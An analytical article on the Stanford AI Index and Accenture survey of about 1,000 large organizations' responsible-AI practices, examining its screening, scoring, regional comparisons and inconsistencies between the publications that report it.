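# The 2024 AI Index and Accenture survey on how far companies have put responsible AI into practice

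## How the survey was carried out

Responsible AI is the practice of building and using AI in ways that control risks such as privacy loss, unfairness, errors and weak security. Outsiders can seldom see how far a company practises it, because most of the work consists of internal rules, tests and reviews. To learn more, researchers at Stanford University and the consulting company Accenture surveyed senior people at about 1,000 large organizations around the world in early 2024, asking what AI risks they saw and what safeguards they had in place. Respondents described their own organizations, and no one outside checked their answers.

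The first results appeared in the AI Index, a yearly report from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI that compiles data on AI. Accenture, a professional services company, helped pay for the survey. Advice on responsible AI is one of the services it sells.

### From the AI Index to a conference paper

Stanford published the 2024 AI Index on 15 April 2024. The Innovator's *The AI Race Is Pushing Companies To Use The Technology Without Guardrails* is one example of the press coverage. The survey filled only part of one chapter, *Responsible AI*, by the Stanford researcher Anka Reuel (2024). Reuel presented some of the findings and said the rest would appear in a "Global State of Responsible AI" report, due in May 2024 according to a footnote and in May or June according to the appendix.

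No report under that title seems to have come out. The fuller results appeared in separate publications instead. In October 2024, Reuel, Connolly and colleagues (2024) described the method and main results in *Responsible AI in the Global Context*, a preprint (a paper posted before other researchers have reviewed it). Accenture published a version for business readers, *From compliance to confidence* (2024), on 11 December. Reuel, Connolly and colleagues presented the peer-reviewed paper, under the same title as the preprint, in June 2025 at FAccT, an academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. Three of the paper's seven authors work at Stanford and four at Accenture.

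Accenture's *Leapfrog with responsible AI*, a 2025 report on companies in Asia and the Pacific, also uses the 2024 survey, with the same dates and sample. Its maturity figures for the region come from the same answers, broken down differently.

Only the 2025 paper includes the definition of responsible AI that respondents saw. It defined responsible AI as designing, developing and deploying AI "with good intention to empower employees and businesses" and with a fair and positive effect on customers and society. An earlier Accenture report uses nearly the same phrase, so the wording probably came from the company. The definition is loose enough that an executive could sincerely believe their company meets it because of its good intentions, even if the company has never tested or audited its AI. The questions that followed were much more concrete, and the survey's value depends on them. Reuel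 and colleagues based them on principles for trustworthy AI from a European Commission expert group. They added questions on leadership, training and governance because principles for individual systems don't cover how a company organizes itself.

### From 15,897 responses to about 1,000 organizations

The researchers considered interviews but chose a questionnaire because it could reach more countries and industries. They had the questions translated into the official languages of the countries surveyed and hired an outside firm, McGuire Research, to find respondents and collect the answers. The firm recruited through LinkedIn, partnerships and other channels, and rewarded people through its own incentive scheme. Taking part was voluntary, and respondents had to consent before starting. The researchers promised them confidentiality. Because the respondents were people the firm could reach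 and who agreed to answer, they form a convenience sample rather than a random sample from a list of all large companies.

At least 15,897 responses came in, by Reuel's count. Ten screening questions then decided who could go on. The questionnaire that Reuel and colleagues printed with their 2025 paper shows where the exits lay:

- **Job.** The survey ended for anyone outside a list of senior posts, such as chief executive, chief risk officer or chief data scientist.
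- **Place and industry.** The organization needed its headquarters in one of 22 countries and its main business in one of 19 industries.
- **Size.** Global revenue in the latest financial year had to reach 500 million dollars.
- **Sight of decisions.** A respondent with no part in responsible-AI decisions and no view of them went no further. Someone who learned of the strategy only after others had settled it could stay.
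- **Use of AI.** Organizations that neither produced, used nor sold AI dropped out, as did those that expected to have no AI systems in the next two years.

The last screening step used two questions. Respondents first selected the AI risks relevant to their organization, or "none". They then indicated whether they expected to come under AI-specific regulation or legal liability within five years. The survey ended only for respondents who answered "none" and then "no". Those who answered "none" but expected regulation, or were unsure about it, continued.

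This rule has a practical basis, because the main questions are about safeguards against the risks a respondent has ticked, and a respondent who has ticked none has little to answer. But it also excludes companies that use AI, see no risks in it and expect no regulator to ask about it. Such companies are probably less likely than others to test their AI carefully. If they are common, the survey overstates how far large companies as a whole have put responsible AI into practice.

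About 1,000 organizations remained after screening, or roughly one for every sixteen responses. Neither the AI Index chapter nor the 2025 paper reports how many responses each screening question removed. Some may have been excluded because of revenue and others because of job title. The researchers also screened for careless answers, which they identified by unusually short completion times or the same answer repeated from one question to the next.

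The survey's percentages therefore describe large organizations that already use AI or soon will, and where a senior person with some knowledge of responsible-AI decisions was willing to spend 25 to 30 minutes on the subject. Nearly all of these organizations see at least one AI risk or think regulation may be coming. The survey leaves out small and medium-sized firms, including many young companies that develop AI but earn little so far. It also leaves out companies with headquarters outside the 22 countries, even if they sell AI in those countries. South Korea and the Netherlands are not among the 22, and South Africa is the only African country included.

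According to Accenture, 30% of the sample is in Europe, 27% in North America, 22% in Asia, 9% in Central and South America and 12% in the rest of the world. The results for Central and South America are therefore based on about 90 organizations. Most accounts of the survey call the respondents "companies", which is not quite exact because 6% of the sample is public services.

Accenture notes in its own report that it also left companies with no responsible-AI initiatives out of its analysis. However, the screening questions let respondents continue after answering that their organization had no specific responsible-AI strategy or plan. Accenture does not explain whether it removed such companies before or after reaching the total of 1,000.

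### One respondent's way through the questionnaire

The survey's list of risks has thirteen named entries and a space for others, which probably explains why Reuel counts fourteen risks and Accenture thirteen. A hypothetical respondent, the chief risk officer of a Spanish insurance company with $3 billion in yearly revenue, passes the first questions easily. She then ticks two risks, "privacy and data governance" and "reliability", which covers output errors and model failure. She leaves fairness blank because her company uses AI mainly to sort incoming claims documents, and it does not occur to her that sorting could disadvantage anyone.

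Some questions concern the organization as a whole, and for each the respondent picks the statement that fits best. On training, for example, the statements range from no official responsible-AI training to ongoing, role-specific training for everyone with responsibilities in the area. The researchers turned these answers into an *organizational maturity* score from 0 to 100, which covers a company's policies, roles, training and processes.

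Then come the mitigation measures. A mitigation measure is a specific step to reduce an AI risk, such as a data audit or a test for harmful behaviour. The questionnaire has 44 of them in eight groups, and the insurer's risk officer sees only those that belong to the risks she has ticked. For data governance there are six:

- assessing whether data is complete, consistent, accurate and free of duplicates when collecting and preparing it;
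- documenting datasets with shortcomings and planning how to repair them;
- checking that the data represents the population among whom the system will operate;
- auditing and updating the data regularly so that it stays relevant;
- checking that the data complies with the law and that people have consented to its use where necessary;
- documenting datasets and keeping them traceable throughout the life of the AI system.

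Respondents rated each measure on a five-step scale. The lowest step is "not applied". "Assess" means that the company is considering the measure but has not yet used it, and "ad hoc" means that it has used the measure case by case. "Rolling out" means that the company has defined requirements and is extending them to all its relevant systems. The highest step, "fully operationalized", means that the company requires the measure for all its relevant AI systems.

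Suppose a respondent's company audits the data behind its fraud-detection system every quarter, but audits other data only when somebody complains. The accurate answer is "ad hoc". If the board has instead adopted a rule that every AI system needs a yearly data audit, she can correctly choose "fully operationalized" even if half the teams have yet to carry one out, because the top level of the scale describes a requirement. Respondents don't have to provide an audit report, a date or the number of systems covered.

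The six measures also only loosely fit the risk she ticked. Most of them concern data quality, as does the printed question. They address privacy mainly through the check on law and consent. Reuel and colleagues also assign the five cybersecurity measures, which include access controls and multi-factor authentication, to privacy and data governance. It is unclear whether someone who ticked privacy but not security saw those five, because the printed questionnaire has no routing notes beside the questions on measures.

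The second of the survey's main scores, *operational maturity*, also runs from 0 to 100 and reflects the share of relevant measures that a company describes as fully operationalized. Which measures are relevant depends on what the respondent considered a risk. A respondent who considered reliability a risk, but not fairness, was asked about six reliability measures, including backup plans for system failures and red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. She was not asked about the five fairness measures, such as comparing a system's performance across demographic groups, so her company's score did not suffer if it had adopted none of them.

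The rest of the half-hour survey covers topics such as the share of the AI budget spent on responsible AI, shortages of skilled staff and obstacles to using generative AI. For the AI Index chapter, where the results were first published, Reuel used only five of the eight groups of measures (data governance, fairness, transparency, reliability and security), which together contain 26 of the 44 measures.

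### Where the published accounts disagree

The publications describe one survey, but they do not describe it identically.

| | AI Index chapter, Reuel | Text of the 2025 paper, Reuel and colleagues | Questionnaire printed with the 2025 paper | Business report, Accenture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | 20 in the main text, 22 in the appendix | 20 | 22 | 22 |
| Questions | 38 | 39 | numbered 1 to 42 | no figure |
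| Respondents | people with sight of responsible-AI decisions | only C-suite | also board members, vice-presidents and directors of AI engineering | C-suite, board members and directors |
| Dates in 2024 | February to March | February to March | no dates | January to March |
| Steps on the answer scale | four, without "assess" | no figure | five | no figure |

Most of these inconsistencies are minor slips in reporting. Twenty-two is the better-supported number of countries, because Accenture names them all and its list matches the one in the questionnaire. The abstract of the 2025 paper gives "20 industries and 19 geographical regions", which is almost certainly a swap of 20 countries and 19 industries. The scale did have a fifth step, "assess", since the paper reports the share of respondents who chose it.

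The number of questions is harder to determine. A few of the 42 appear to be alternatives for different respondents, such as one for organizations that use other companies' generative AI and another for those that develop their own. This could explain a lower total. But Reuel and colleagues also refer in their methods section to several questions by numbers that do not match the printed list, so the numbering must have changed between the survey and the paper.

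The disagreement over who responded matters more for the results. The 2025 paper describes the sample as made up entirely of C-suite executives, the top managers with "chief" in their titles. The printed questionnaire also allows board members, who rank above them, and engineering directors, who rank below, and Accenture's description of the sample includes both board members and directors. A director of AI engineering may know which models were tested last month, while a board member may know only that a testing policy exists. Neither the paper nor Accenture's report gives the number of respondents in each post or compares their answers.

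## What companies reported, worldwide and by region

Companies named privacy more often than any other risk. Reuel reports that 51% of the roughly 1,000 companies named privacy and data governance as relevant to their AI, 47% named security, 45% reliability and 44% transparency. Fairness was well below these, at 29%. Companies also named risks from human interaction, such as misuse or overreliance on AI (35%), loss of customers' trust (34%), harm to society (33%), environmental damage (30%) and breaches of the law (29%). Only 12% named business risks such as poor returns on AI.

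Companies selected an average of 4.4 of the thirteen listed risks. Accenture interprets this as a sign that most companies underestimate the risks they face, which may be true, but the average alone is not enough to show it. For example, a mining company that uses AI only to predict pump failures has little reason to select fairness or deepfakes, so its short list may be accurate. Showing underestimation would require comparing the risks each company selected with the AI systems it runs, and the survey did not collect data on those systems.

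### Measures fully in place

Of the measures that respondents rated for each risk they had ticked, Reuel counted only those that got the top answer, "fully operationalized".

| Area | Companies naming the risk | Average number of measures fully operationalized | As a share of the list | Companies with none | Companies with more than half | Companies with all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy and data governance | 51% | 2.2 of 6 | 37% | 10% | not given | under 0.6% |
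| Security | 47% | 1.94 of 5 | 39% | 10% | 28% | not given |
| Reliability | 45% | 2.16 of 6 | 36% | 12% | 13% | not given |
| Transparency | 44% | 1.43 of 4 | 36% | 12% | 8% | under 0.7% |
| Fairness | 29% | 1.97 of 5 | 39% | not given | not given | not given |

The columns after the second cover only the companies that named the risk in question. The fairness average comes from about 290 companies. The other 710 or so did not name fairness as a risk, so the average doesn't measure what they do to prevent discrimination. The same limit applies to the chapter's most reassuring figure, that 90% of companies have at least one data governance measure fully in place. That is 90% of the 51% that named the risk, or about 46% of the whole sample.

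The five areas look more alike when measured by the share of each list that companies had put into practice, which was about the same for all five, between 36% and 39%. Reuel writes that fewer companies fully operationalized transparency measures than measures in other areas, and 1.43 does look low beside 2.2, but the transparency list has only four entries. List length also affects the column for "more than half". A company passes that mark with three of five security measures (60%), but it needs four of six for reliability (67%) and three of four for transparency (75%). These different thresholds explain some of the gap between 28% and 8%.

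Very few companies reported a complete set of measures. For data governance and transparency, the shares that did amount to at most three companies each. This is less bad than it sounds, because complete sets would be rare even if each measure were fairly common. If each of the six data governance measures is in place at 37% of companies, and having one makes a company no more likely to have another, only about 0.3% of companies (0.37 to the sixth power) will have all six.

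The real figure should still be clearly higher than that, because a company that takes data governance seriously would tend to have several of the measures at once. The researchers' screening for careless answers may have lowered it, because an executive whose company had put everything into practice would have given the same answer repeatedly and could have been mistaken for a careless respondent. Nobody has published the number of respondents removed for this reason.

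At the other end, about 7% of all companies had no measure fully operationalized for any risk they named, according to Reuel and colleagues.

### What "partly operationalized" means

In the AI Index charts, most companies fall into the band labelled "1–50%", which means they have fully operationalized up to half of the measures. The band does not show how much progress they have made on the others.

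Reuel and colleagues partly fill this gap by reporting the full range of answers for two groups of measures. For each of the six data measures, between 43% and 50% of respondents chose "fully operationalized". (Those shares add up to about 2.75 fully operationalized measures per company instead of 2.2, one of several mismatches between the publications.) Another 32% to 36% chose "rolling out", 12% to 15% "ad hoc", 2% to 10% "assess" and at most 1.2% "not applied". The answers were similar for the human interaction measures, which include filters against misuse and training for users.

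When a company has not fully operationalized a measure, its respondent usually says that work is under way. Some summaries omit this. For example, Accenture reports that over half of companies have no systematic process for identifying AI risks, but 43% of all companies said they were defining or rolling out such a process. Fewer than 9% had no structured approach at all.

A respondent could choose "rolling out" in the first week of a three-year programme or in the last, so it would also be a mistake to treat that answer as nearly finished. Similarly, "ad hoc" could mean a single use of a measure on a single system. Counting only the top answer avoids guessing at such differences but produces some odd results. For example, a company that is rolling out all six data measures counts as having none, which is one fewer than a company that requires one measure everywhere and has never considered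 the other five.

### Why a count of measures is not a count of risks removed

The AI Index chapter lists among its main findings that most companies have "only mitigated a portion of these risks". The survey can't support that wording, because companies reported which measures they had, but not how well those measures worked. The hypothetical Spanish insurer could regularly audit all its data, find the same error every year and never fix it. It could also catch most of its errors with a good set of tests, which is only one of the six reliability measures.

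The individual measures also differ greatly in difficulty. One of the five security measures is basic hygiene, such as multi-factor authentication. 41% of respondents said their company required it for all relevant AI systems, which is surprisingly low for organizations of this size. Many large companies may run AI systems without ordinary protections, or respondents may have taken "all" very literally and reported less than full adoption because of a few exceptions. The figure for red teaming, which takes much more specialized skill, was not much lower, at 34%.

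Some measures do not suit every company. According to Accenture, 38% of the companies buy AI models but develop none. Such a company can hardly use "technical bias mitigation techniques during model development", one of the five fairness measures, because its supplier does the development. One transparency measure is to prefer simpler models where people need to understand the decisions, and a company whose models are all simple already may have no rule about this. The answer scale had no "not applicable" option, so respondents in this position had to choose a lower answer, which counted against their company. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of this option on some questions may have affected the answers. A company with two of the five fairness measures may therefore have neglected the other three or had no use for them.

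### Differences between regions

Accenture's breakdown of the sample gives the approximate number of companies in each region. The percentages come from Reuel's charts.

| Region | Companies | Privacy | Security | Reliability | Transparency | Fairness | Average number of risks chosen | More than half of measures in place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 220 | 55% | 51% | 41% | 38% | 31% | 4.99 | 25% |
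| Europe | 300 | 56% | 42% | 45% | 49% | 34% | 4.32 | 18% |
| North America | 270 | 42% | 49% | 47% | 43% | 20% | 4.19 | 17% |
| Latin America | 90 | 52% | 43% | 37% | 44% | 33% | 3.64 | 25% |
| Rest of the world | 120 | 51% | 51% | 55% | 43% | 28% | 4.56 | 26% |

The two sources fit together well. Weighting the regional percentages by the number of companies reproduces the worldwide figure for all five risks.

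Reuel describes privacy and data governance risks as the leading concerns across the globe, which is true of the sample as a whole and of Asia, Europe and Latin America. But in North America, companies named security (49%), reliability (47%) and transparency (43%) more often than privacy (42%). Outside these four regions, reliability was the top concern. Privacy tops the worldwide list largely because European and Asian companies, which make up just over half of the sample, named it so often.

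North America is also the exception on privacy and fairness, the two risks whose regional gaps have drawn attention. In the other four regions, 51% to 56% of companies named privacy and 28% to 34% named fairness. Only 20% of North American companies named fairness.

The last column covers the 26 measures in the AI Index chapter. Reuel's text gives the figures for Asia, Europe and North America, and the chart adds those for the other two regions, which are as high as Asia's. Latin America is unusual in having many companies at both extremes. A quarter had more than half of the measures fully in place, but 18% had none, compared with 7% in Asia and roughly 5% in Europe and North America. This may be partly because Latin American companies chose few risks. If the chart measures each company only against the lists it saw, a company that ticked only transparency was measured on four items and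 could easily have none or more than half in place. A company that ticked all five risks would need 14 of 26 to have more than half.

Among companies that did name a risk, the regions look much more alike. North American companies were the least likely to name fairness, yet those that did had 1.98 of the five fairness measures fully in place, slightly more than in Europe (1.94) or Asia (1.80). On transparency the regional averages run only from 1.38 to 1.50. They vary more on data governance, from 1.90 in the rest of the world to 2.51 in Latin America, but industries differ by almost as much, from 1.96 in aerospace, automotive and transport to 2.52 in communication, media and technology. (The regional averages for security are unusable, since all five are higher than the worldwide average.)

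### Chance, law or habits of answering

Under each of the regional charts Reuel notes that not all differences are statistically significant, without marking which ones are. The group sizes make it possible to check. For the gap on privacy between Europe (56% of 300 companies) and North America (42% of 270), the standard error is

√(0.56 × 0.44 / 300 + 0.42 × 0.58 / 270) ≈ 0.042.

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 8 percentage points. The gap is therefore 14 points, give or take 8, and is unlikely to be due to chance alone. With 200 companies in each region, the margin would have been about 10 points, and with 100 it would have been almost 14, about as wide as the gap. Comparisons with Latin America are weak because the survey included only 90 companies there.

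The gap on fairness between Europe and North America is also 14 points, with a margin of about 7. Five risks and five regions allow fifty such comparisons, of which two or three would pass the usual significance test by chance. These two gaps are large enough to remain significant after correcting for this, but some other differences are too small. Asia's lead over North America in the share of companies with more than half of the measures (25% against 17%) only just exceeds its margin, and its lead over Europe is within the margin. North America's preference for security over privacy could also be partly due to chance.

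These margins assume a random sample, but the survey used a convenience sample. If the recruiting firm found more bankers in one region and more manufacturers in another, the regions' results would differ for that reason alone. No published table splits the answers by both region and industry.

Even if the gaps are real differences in what executives answered, they could have different causes. Law may explain the gap on privacy. The European Union has had a strict general law on personal data since 2018, China and India have passed their own, and the United States has no federal equivalent. An executive whose company could be fined over personal data has good reason to name privacy as a risk. Law is a poor explanation for the answers on fairness, however. North American companies named fairness least, even though the United States has long-established laws against discrimination and the questionnaire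 gave New York's law on AI bias as an example of regulation. The wording may have played a part, though this is a guess that the survey offers no way to test. What the AI Index calls fairness appeared in the questionnaire as "Diversity & Non-discrimination risks", and "diversity" was a politically loaded word in the United States in 2024.

Respondents ticked the risks they considered relevant to their AI, so a low figure does not necessarily mean neglect. An executive may have left privacy unticked because nobody at the company had thought about it, or because the company keeps personal data out of its AI systems.

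Survey researchers have long known that answering habits also tend to differ between countries. Some people agree more readily with any statement, and some prefer the ends of a scale while others keep to the middle. Reuel and colleagues list cultural influences as a limitation of their study but do not estimate their size.

Asian respondents ticked 4.99 risks on average, 19% more than the North American average of 4.19. If North Americans had ticked every box 19% more often, 50% of them would have named privacy, and the 13-point gap with Asia would have shrunk to 5. By this rough estimate, more than half of that gap could come from a general readiness to tick boxes, although Asian companies may equally well face more risks. Such readiness can't explain the gap between Europe and North America, the best-supported regional difference in the survey, because respondents in the two regions ticked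 almost the same number of risks (4.32 and 4.19).

The questions on measures are more exposed to this problem because a measure counts only if the respondent chooses "fully operationalized", the end point of the scale. In a country where people tend to choose the extremes, companies would appear to have more safeguards in place than companies elsewhere that do the same things. Translation could have a similar effect if the phrase sounded stricter in one language than in another. Researchers sometimes deal with this by having every respondent rate the same fictional company and then comparing the ratings. The printed questionnaire contains no such exercise, so regional differences in the figures on measures could reflect what companies do, how respondents answer, or both.

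### Who should handle the risks of foundation models

When asked about generative AI, 88% of respondents agreed or strongly agreed that companies that develop foundation models, rather than the organizations using them, "will be responsible for the mitigation of all associated risks". Foundation models are large general-purpose models on which other companies build their products. Respondents also largely saw a need for international rules, with 86% agreeing that generative AI is enough of a threat to need globally agreed governance.

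The 88% figure is striking because developers can't control everything that goes wrong with their models. A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but it can't stop a bank's employee from pasting customer records into the wrong tool, or decide whether a hospital checks the model's summaries before doctors rely on them. Reuel and colleagues suggest that uncertainty about who is responsible may be one reason many companies have put so few measures fully into practice.

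The percentage may overstate how firmly respondents hold this view. "Will be responsible" can be a prediction about the law or an opinion about who ought to act. Most respondents also agreed with another statement in the same list, that employees and end users will play a pivotal role in identifying and mitigating risks (72% according to Reuel and colleagues, 92% according to Accenture). The two statements are in tension, though they don't strictly contradict each other, and such broad agreement with both suggests that some people were inclined to agree with statements in general.

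Accenture reports that only 43% of the companies acquiring AI models had robust procurement measures, such as regulatory checks and third-party audits. How companies deal with their suppliers is better evidence than their agreement with survey statements. A company that expects its supplier to handle all the risks has good reason to check the supplier and write that duty into the contract.

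## How well the survey's scores and conclusions hold up

Reuel and colleagues conclude that companies plan for responsible AI much better than they carry it out. They base this on the two maturity scores, each divided into five levels.

| Level | Score | Companies by organizational maturity | Companies by operational maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 0 to 12.5 | 0.0% | 9.3% |
| Assessing | 12.5 to 37.5 | 2.7% | 43.3% |
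| Determined | 37.5 to 62.5 | 25.0% | 40.6% |
| Managed | 62.5 to 87.5 | 63.4% | 6.0% |
| Optimized | 87.5 to 100 | 8.9% | 0.8% |

The survey places 72.3% of companies in the top two levels of organizational maturity, but only 6.8% in the top two levels of operational maturity. The researchers warn that customers and others may trust companies with this gap more than their safeguards deserve. That may be right, but much of the gap could come from how the researchers turned answers into points.

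### Two scores with different rules

The answers to each organizational question are worth 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 points, and a company's organizational maturity is its average across all these questions. Companies earn points for unfinished work, such as 50 for still rolling out a structured way to identify AI risks and 75 for still rolling out a risk management framework. Operational maturity is also an average, but a mitigation measure earns 100 points if it is fully operationalized and 0 otherwise.

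Suppose the hypothetical Spanish insurer has fully operationalized two of its six data measures and is rolling out the other four. It scores 200/6, or 33, because measures still being rolled out earn no points, and this puts it in the "Assessing" level. If "rolling out" earned 75 points, as the fourth of five answers does on the organizational questions, the insurer would score (200 + 300)/6, or 83, and move up two levels to "Managed". Under the actual scoring, a company still rolling out all six measures is placed in "Initial", the level described in the survey as being for organizations that do not mitigate the risks they have identified.

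The published answers allow a rough estimate of how much this matters. The average organizational score is about 70 and the average operational score about 35. Only the data and human interaction measures have a full published range of answers. Under the strict rule, they average 46 and 45 points. With partial credit (75 for "rolling out", 50 for "ad hoc" and 25 for "assess"), both would average about 79, which is higher than the average organizational score.

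Companies have fully operationalized fewer of the other measures. If their remaining answers follow the pattern in these two groups, partial credit would bring the average for all measures to about 75. The scoring rule could therefore account for the whole difference between the two averages.

The scores can also be made comparable by applying a strict rule to both. Accenture reports that 76% of companies have a fully operationalized governance model and 57% have fully operationalized monitoring. The figure for risk identification in the 2025 paper is 48%. These three average 60%, compared with about 35% for the measures, which leaves a gap of roughly 25 points. Counting only the top answer on the organizational questions would be too harsh, because it usually requires more than full operation, such as dedicated resources for anticipating new risks. The gap is 35 points as published, about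 25 if both scores are strict, and possibly zero if both give partial credit.

The strict rule is a reasonable way to measure complete adoption. If a bank tests three of its ten credit models for bias, the tests do nothing for applicants assessed by the other seven. Executives who don't want to admit that little has happened can also easily answer "rolling out". But the same arguments apply to a half-finished training programme or risk framework, and a score based on the strict rule can't be fairly compared with one that rewards partial adoption. Reuel and colleagues explain why they gave all measures equal weight, but not why unfinished measures earn nothing.

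The paper also stresses that no company reached the top level on both scores. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because only eight companies reached that level for operational maturity and 89 for organizational maturity. If the two scores were unrelated, the chance that none of the eight would be among the 89 would be about 47% (0.911⁸).

### Whether regulation goes with lower maturity

Reuel and colleagues also report that companies more exposed to AI regulation score lower on both kinds of maturity. They suggest that regulation and a larger number of risks complicate mitigation. However, their tables point to the opposite relationship between regulation and maturity, as the following check shows. The check is this report's calculation, not a published result.

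Question 10 is the screening question about expected regulation. The paper's regressions give these two lines for organizational maturity:

- score = 69.10 + 0.189 × number of risks named
- score = 74.95 − 2.132 × answer to question 10

The second slope is negative, but the researchers don't state how they turned the answers into numbers. Regulated companies score lower if high numbers mean more regulation, and higher if high numbers mean less.

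The constants make it possible to find out, because a regression line of this kind always passes through the averages. Putting in the average number of risks therefore gives the average score. Companies named 4.4 risks on average, so their average score is 69.10 + 0.189 × 4.4, or about 69.9. The line for question 10 must give the same average score if it covers the same companies.

In the questionnaire, the answers run from "already subject" to regulation, through "within 3 years", "within 5 years" and "no", to "unsure". The preprint by Reuel and colleagues numbers them 1 to 5 in that order. The shares of companies choosing them were 22%, 45%, 9%, 22% and 1%. These add up to 99% because of rounding, so the average answer is

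(1 × 22 + 2 × 45 + 3 × 9 + 4 × 22 + 5 × 1) / 99 ≈ 2.34.

The second line then gives 74.95 − 2.132 × 2.34, or about 70.0, close to the 69.9 from the first line. The two lines also nearly agree for operational maturity, with 36.6 from the line for the number of risks and 36.5 from the line for question 10. Codings in which higher numbers mean more regulation fit less well.

| Possible coding of question 10 | Average answer | Organizational score (should be 69.9) | Operational score (should be 36.6) |
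|---|---|---|---|
| Printed order, from already regulated = 1 to unsure = 5 | 2.34 | 70.0 | 36.5 |
| Printed order reversed | 3.66 | 67.2 | 33.5 |
| No = 1 up to already regulated = 4, "unsure" left out | 2.68 | 69.2 | 35.8 |
| No = 0, unsure = 1, up to already regulated = 4 | 2.44 | 69.7 | 36.3 |

The last coding comes fairly close, but rounding in the published percentages is too small to explain the remaining difference. The researchers almost certainly used the printed order, in which a higher number mostly means less regulation, though only the individual answers could confirm this. If they did, the negative slopes mean that companies already under regulation report *higher* maturity, the reverse of the paper's reading. The lines predict an organizational score of 72.8 for companies already regulated and 66.4 for those expecting no regulation, and operational scores of 39.6 and 32.7.

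This doesn't show that regulation makes companies more careful. Companies with a well-run responsible-AI programme may know better which laws apply to them, and the regressions don't control for industry, region or company size. The relationship is also weak, with answers to question 10 accounting for about 3% of the variation in organizational scores and 2% in operational scores.

Accenture interprets the survey differently from the paper, although several people worked on both publications. It notes that responsible AI is more mature in countries such as India, Singapore and Germany, and suggests that policy, investment and regulation there probably help. The corrected reading of question 10 fits this explanation better.

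One result gives the paper's view some support. In a regression on all thirteen risks together, companies that named risk number twelve scored 4.0 points lower on operational maturity. Reuel and colleagues call this risk accountability, but the twelfth risk in the printed questionnaire is compliance with the law. Accountability is eleventh, and risk eleven makes almost no difference to the score. If the numbering follows the questionnaire, companies that worry about breaking the law have fewer measures fully in place. But worrying about this is not the same as being under regulation, and a company may well worry because it knows its safeguards are incomplete.

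The paper is right that operational scores fall as the number of risks rises, but the relationship is weak. Each additional risk is associated with a score 0.65 points lower, and the number of risks accounts for less than half a percent of the variation in scores.

### Results that contradict each other

Reuel gives a worldwide security average of 1.94 fully operationalized measures out of five. This is lower than every regional average, which range from 2.24 to 2.46, so some of these figures must be wrong. The regional ones probably are, because the industry averages, which range from 1.80 to 2.23, fit the worldwide figure well. The shares of companies with each security measure, given in the 2025 paper, also add up to a similar 1.87 measures per company.

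The same addition gives 1.43 for transparency, exactly the average in the AI Index chapter. For reliability it gives 1.89, compared with 2.16 in the chapter, and the mismatch for data governance is even larger. On either set of figures, the average company has fully operationalized less than half of the measures in each area, but because the two sets don't always match, small differences between areas mean little.

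A more obvious problem is that Reuel and colleagues write that many Latin American organizations are at the "Initial" level of organizational maturity, but their chart for the whole sample puts 0.0% of companies at that level. Even one company in a sample of 1,000 would have appeared as 0.1%, so there can't have been any in Latin America. They may have meant the next level up, "Assessing", but only 27 companies worldwide are in it. They refer readers to an appendix for the regional scores, but in the 2025 version its maturity charts cover only industries.

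Several smaller contradictions concern results that readers might want to quote:

- **Typical operational maturity.** The results section places most organizations at a middle level. The chart puts 52.6% in the bottom two.
- **Ethics boards.** The main text reports an AI ethics board at 45.5% of organizations, while a chart in the appendix appears to give 25%. The figures for a dedicated responsible-AI executive differ as well, at 25.2% and 42%.
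- **Industries.** Reuel and colleagues describe healthcare, life sciences and technology as more mature than natural resources and utilities. Accenture reports no significant differences between industries, then names leaders and laggards on the next page.
- **Privacy.** The paper's discussion of its regressions suggests that privacy concerns could hold back operational maturity. The estimated effect is 0.2 points, with a p-value of 0.865, so the data give no sign of an effect.

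None of these errors changes the basic finding that few companies report complete safeguards. But they suggest that nobody checked the text carefully against the tables, so figures that appear in only one place deserve some caution.

### Biases the authors admit

Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have given answers that made themselves or their organizations look good (social-desirability bias). They also list as limitations their convenience sample and possible self-selection, since companies proud of their work may be more willing to take part. They advise caution in applying the results to other companies.

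Some answers look flattering. In the survey, 79% of respondents said that their chief executive or board takes full responsibility for responsible AI and leads the work on it, and none chose "no active/explicit involvement". One possible explanation is that chief executives and board members could take the survey, so some were rating their own involvement. Another is that the screening questions had already removed many of the least interested companies.

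Besides screening out careless answers, the researchers tried to limit such biases through anonymity, pre-testing, indirect questions, response timing and reverse-coding. These steps probably helped in some ways:

- **Anonymity** gives executives less reason to protect their company's reputation. But it doesn't help if they sincerely overrate their company, and it prevents outsiders from checking individual answers later.
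- **Response timing and screening for identical answers** catch people who aren't paying attention. An executive who spends half an hour carefully exaggerating would pass.
- **Reverse-coding** means wording some questions in the opposite direction, so that people who agree with everything contradict themselves. The printed questions on measures all run in the same direction, from "not applied" to "fully operationalized".
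- **Indirect questions** ask, for example, what similar companies do, which people may answer more frankly. The questions behind the two maturity scores ask directly about the respondent's own organization.

None of these methods corrects for companies that didn't take part. Self-selection and flattering answers would both make large companies look better than they are, so the true share with complete safeguards is probably no higher than the survey suggests. One exception is that board members who don't know about routine tests may underreport what their companies do.

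### Accenture's interest in the result

Accenture helped pay for the survey and sells advice to the kind of companies surveyed. Its report describes how it helped a consumer healthcare company write AI principles and policies, screen its AI applications for risks and design a way of managing them. The report ends with five priorities for companies, based partly on work with clients.

The report uses its own scoring. It adds a third score, for safeguards on generative AI, and averages the three with equal weight. It then sorts the 1,000 companies into four stages:

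| Stage | Share of companies |
|---|---|
| Setting responsible AI principles | 8% |
| Establishing a responsible AI program | 78% |
| Putting responsible AI into practice | 14% |
| Becoming a responsible AI pioneer | 0% |

The company that Accenture uses to illustrate the third stage is Accenture itself.

The second stage is large partly because Accenture averages three scores. On organizational maturity alone, only 25% of companies are in that stage, and on operational maturity alone, 40% are. But a company with an organizational score of 75 and scores of 35 and 40 on the other two averages 50, which puts it in the second stage. Averaging also makes the top stage very hard to reach. Judging by the shares it gives for each separate score, Accenture appears to have used the same boundaries as the paper and merged the lowest two levels. If so, a company with perfect organizational and generative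 AI scores would still need 62.5 for operational maturity, and only 6.8% of companies score that high.

Some of the report's business claims rest on even weaker evidence. Executives estimated that becoming a pioneer would raise a company's AI-related revenue by 18% on average, and that one major AI incident would reduce its market value by 24%. The first figure is a guess, since no company has experience of being a pioneer. The questionnaire printed with the 2025 paper does not include the questions behind either estimate.

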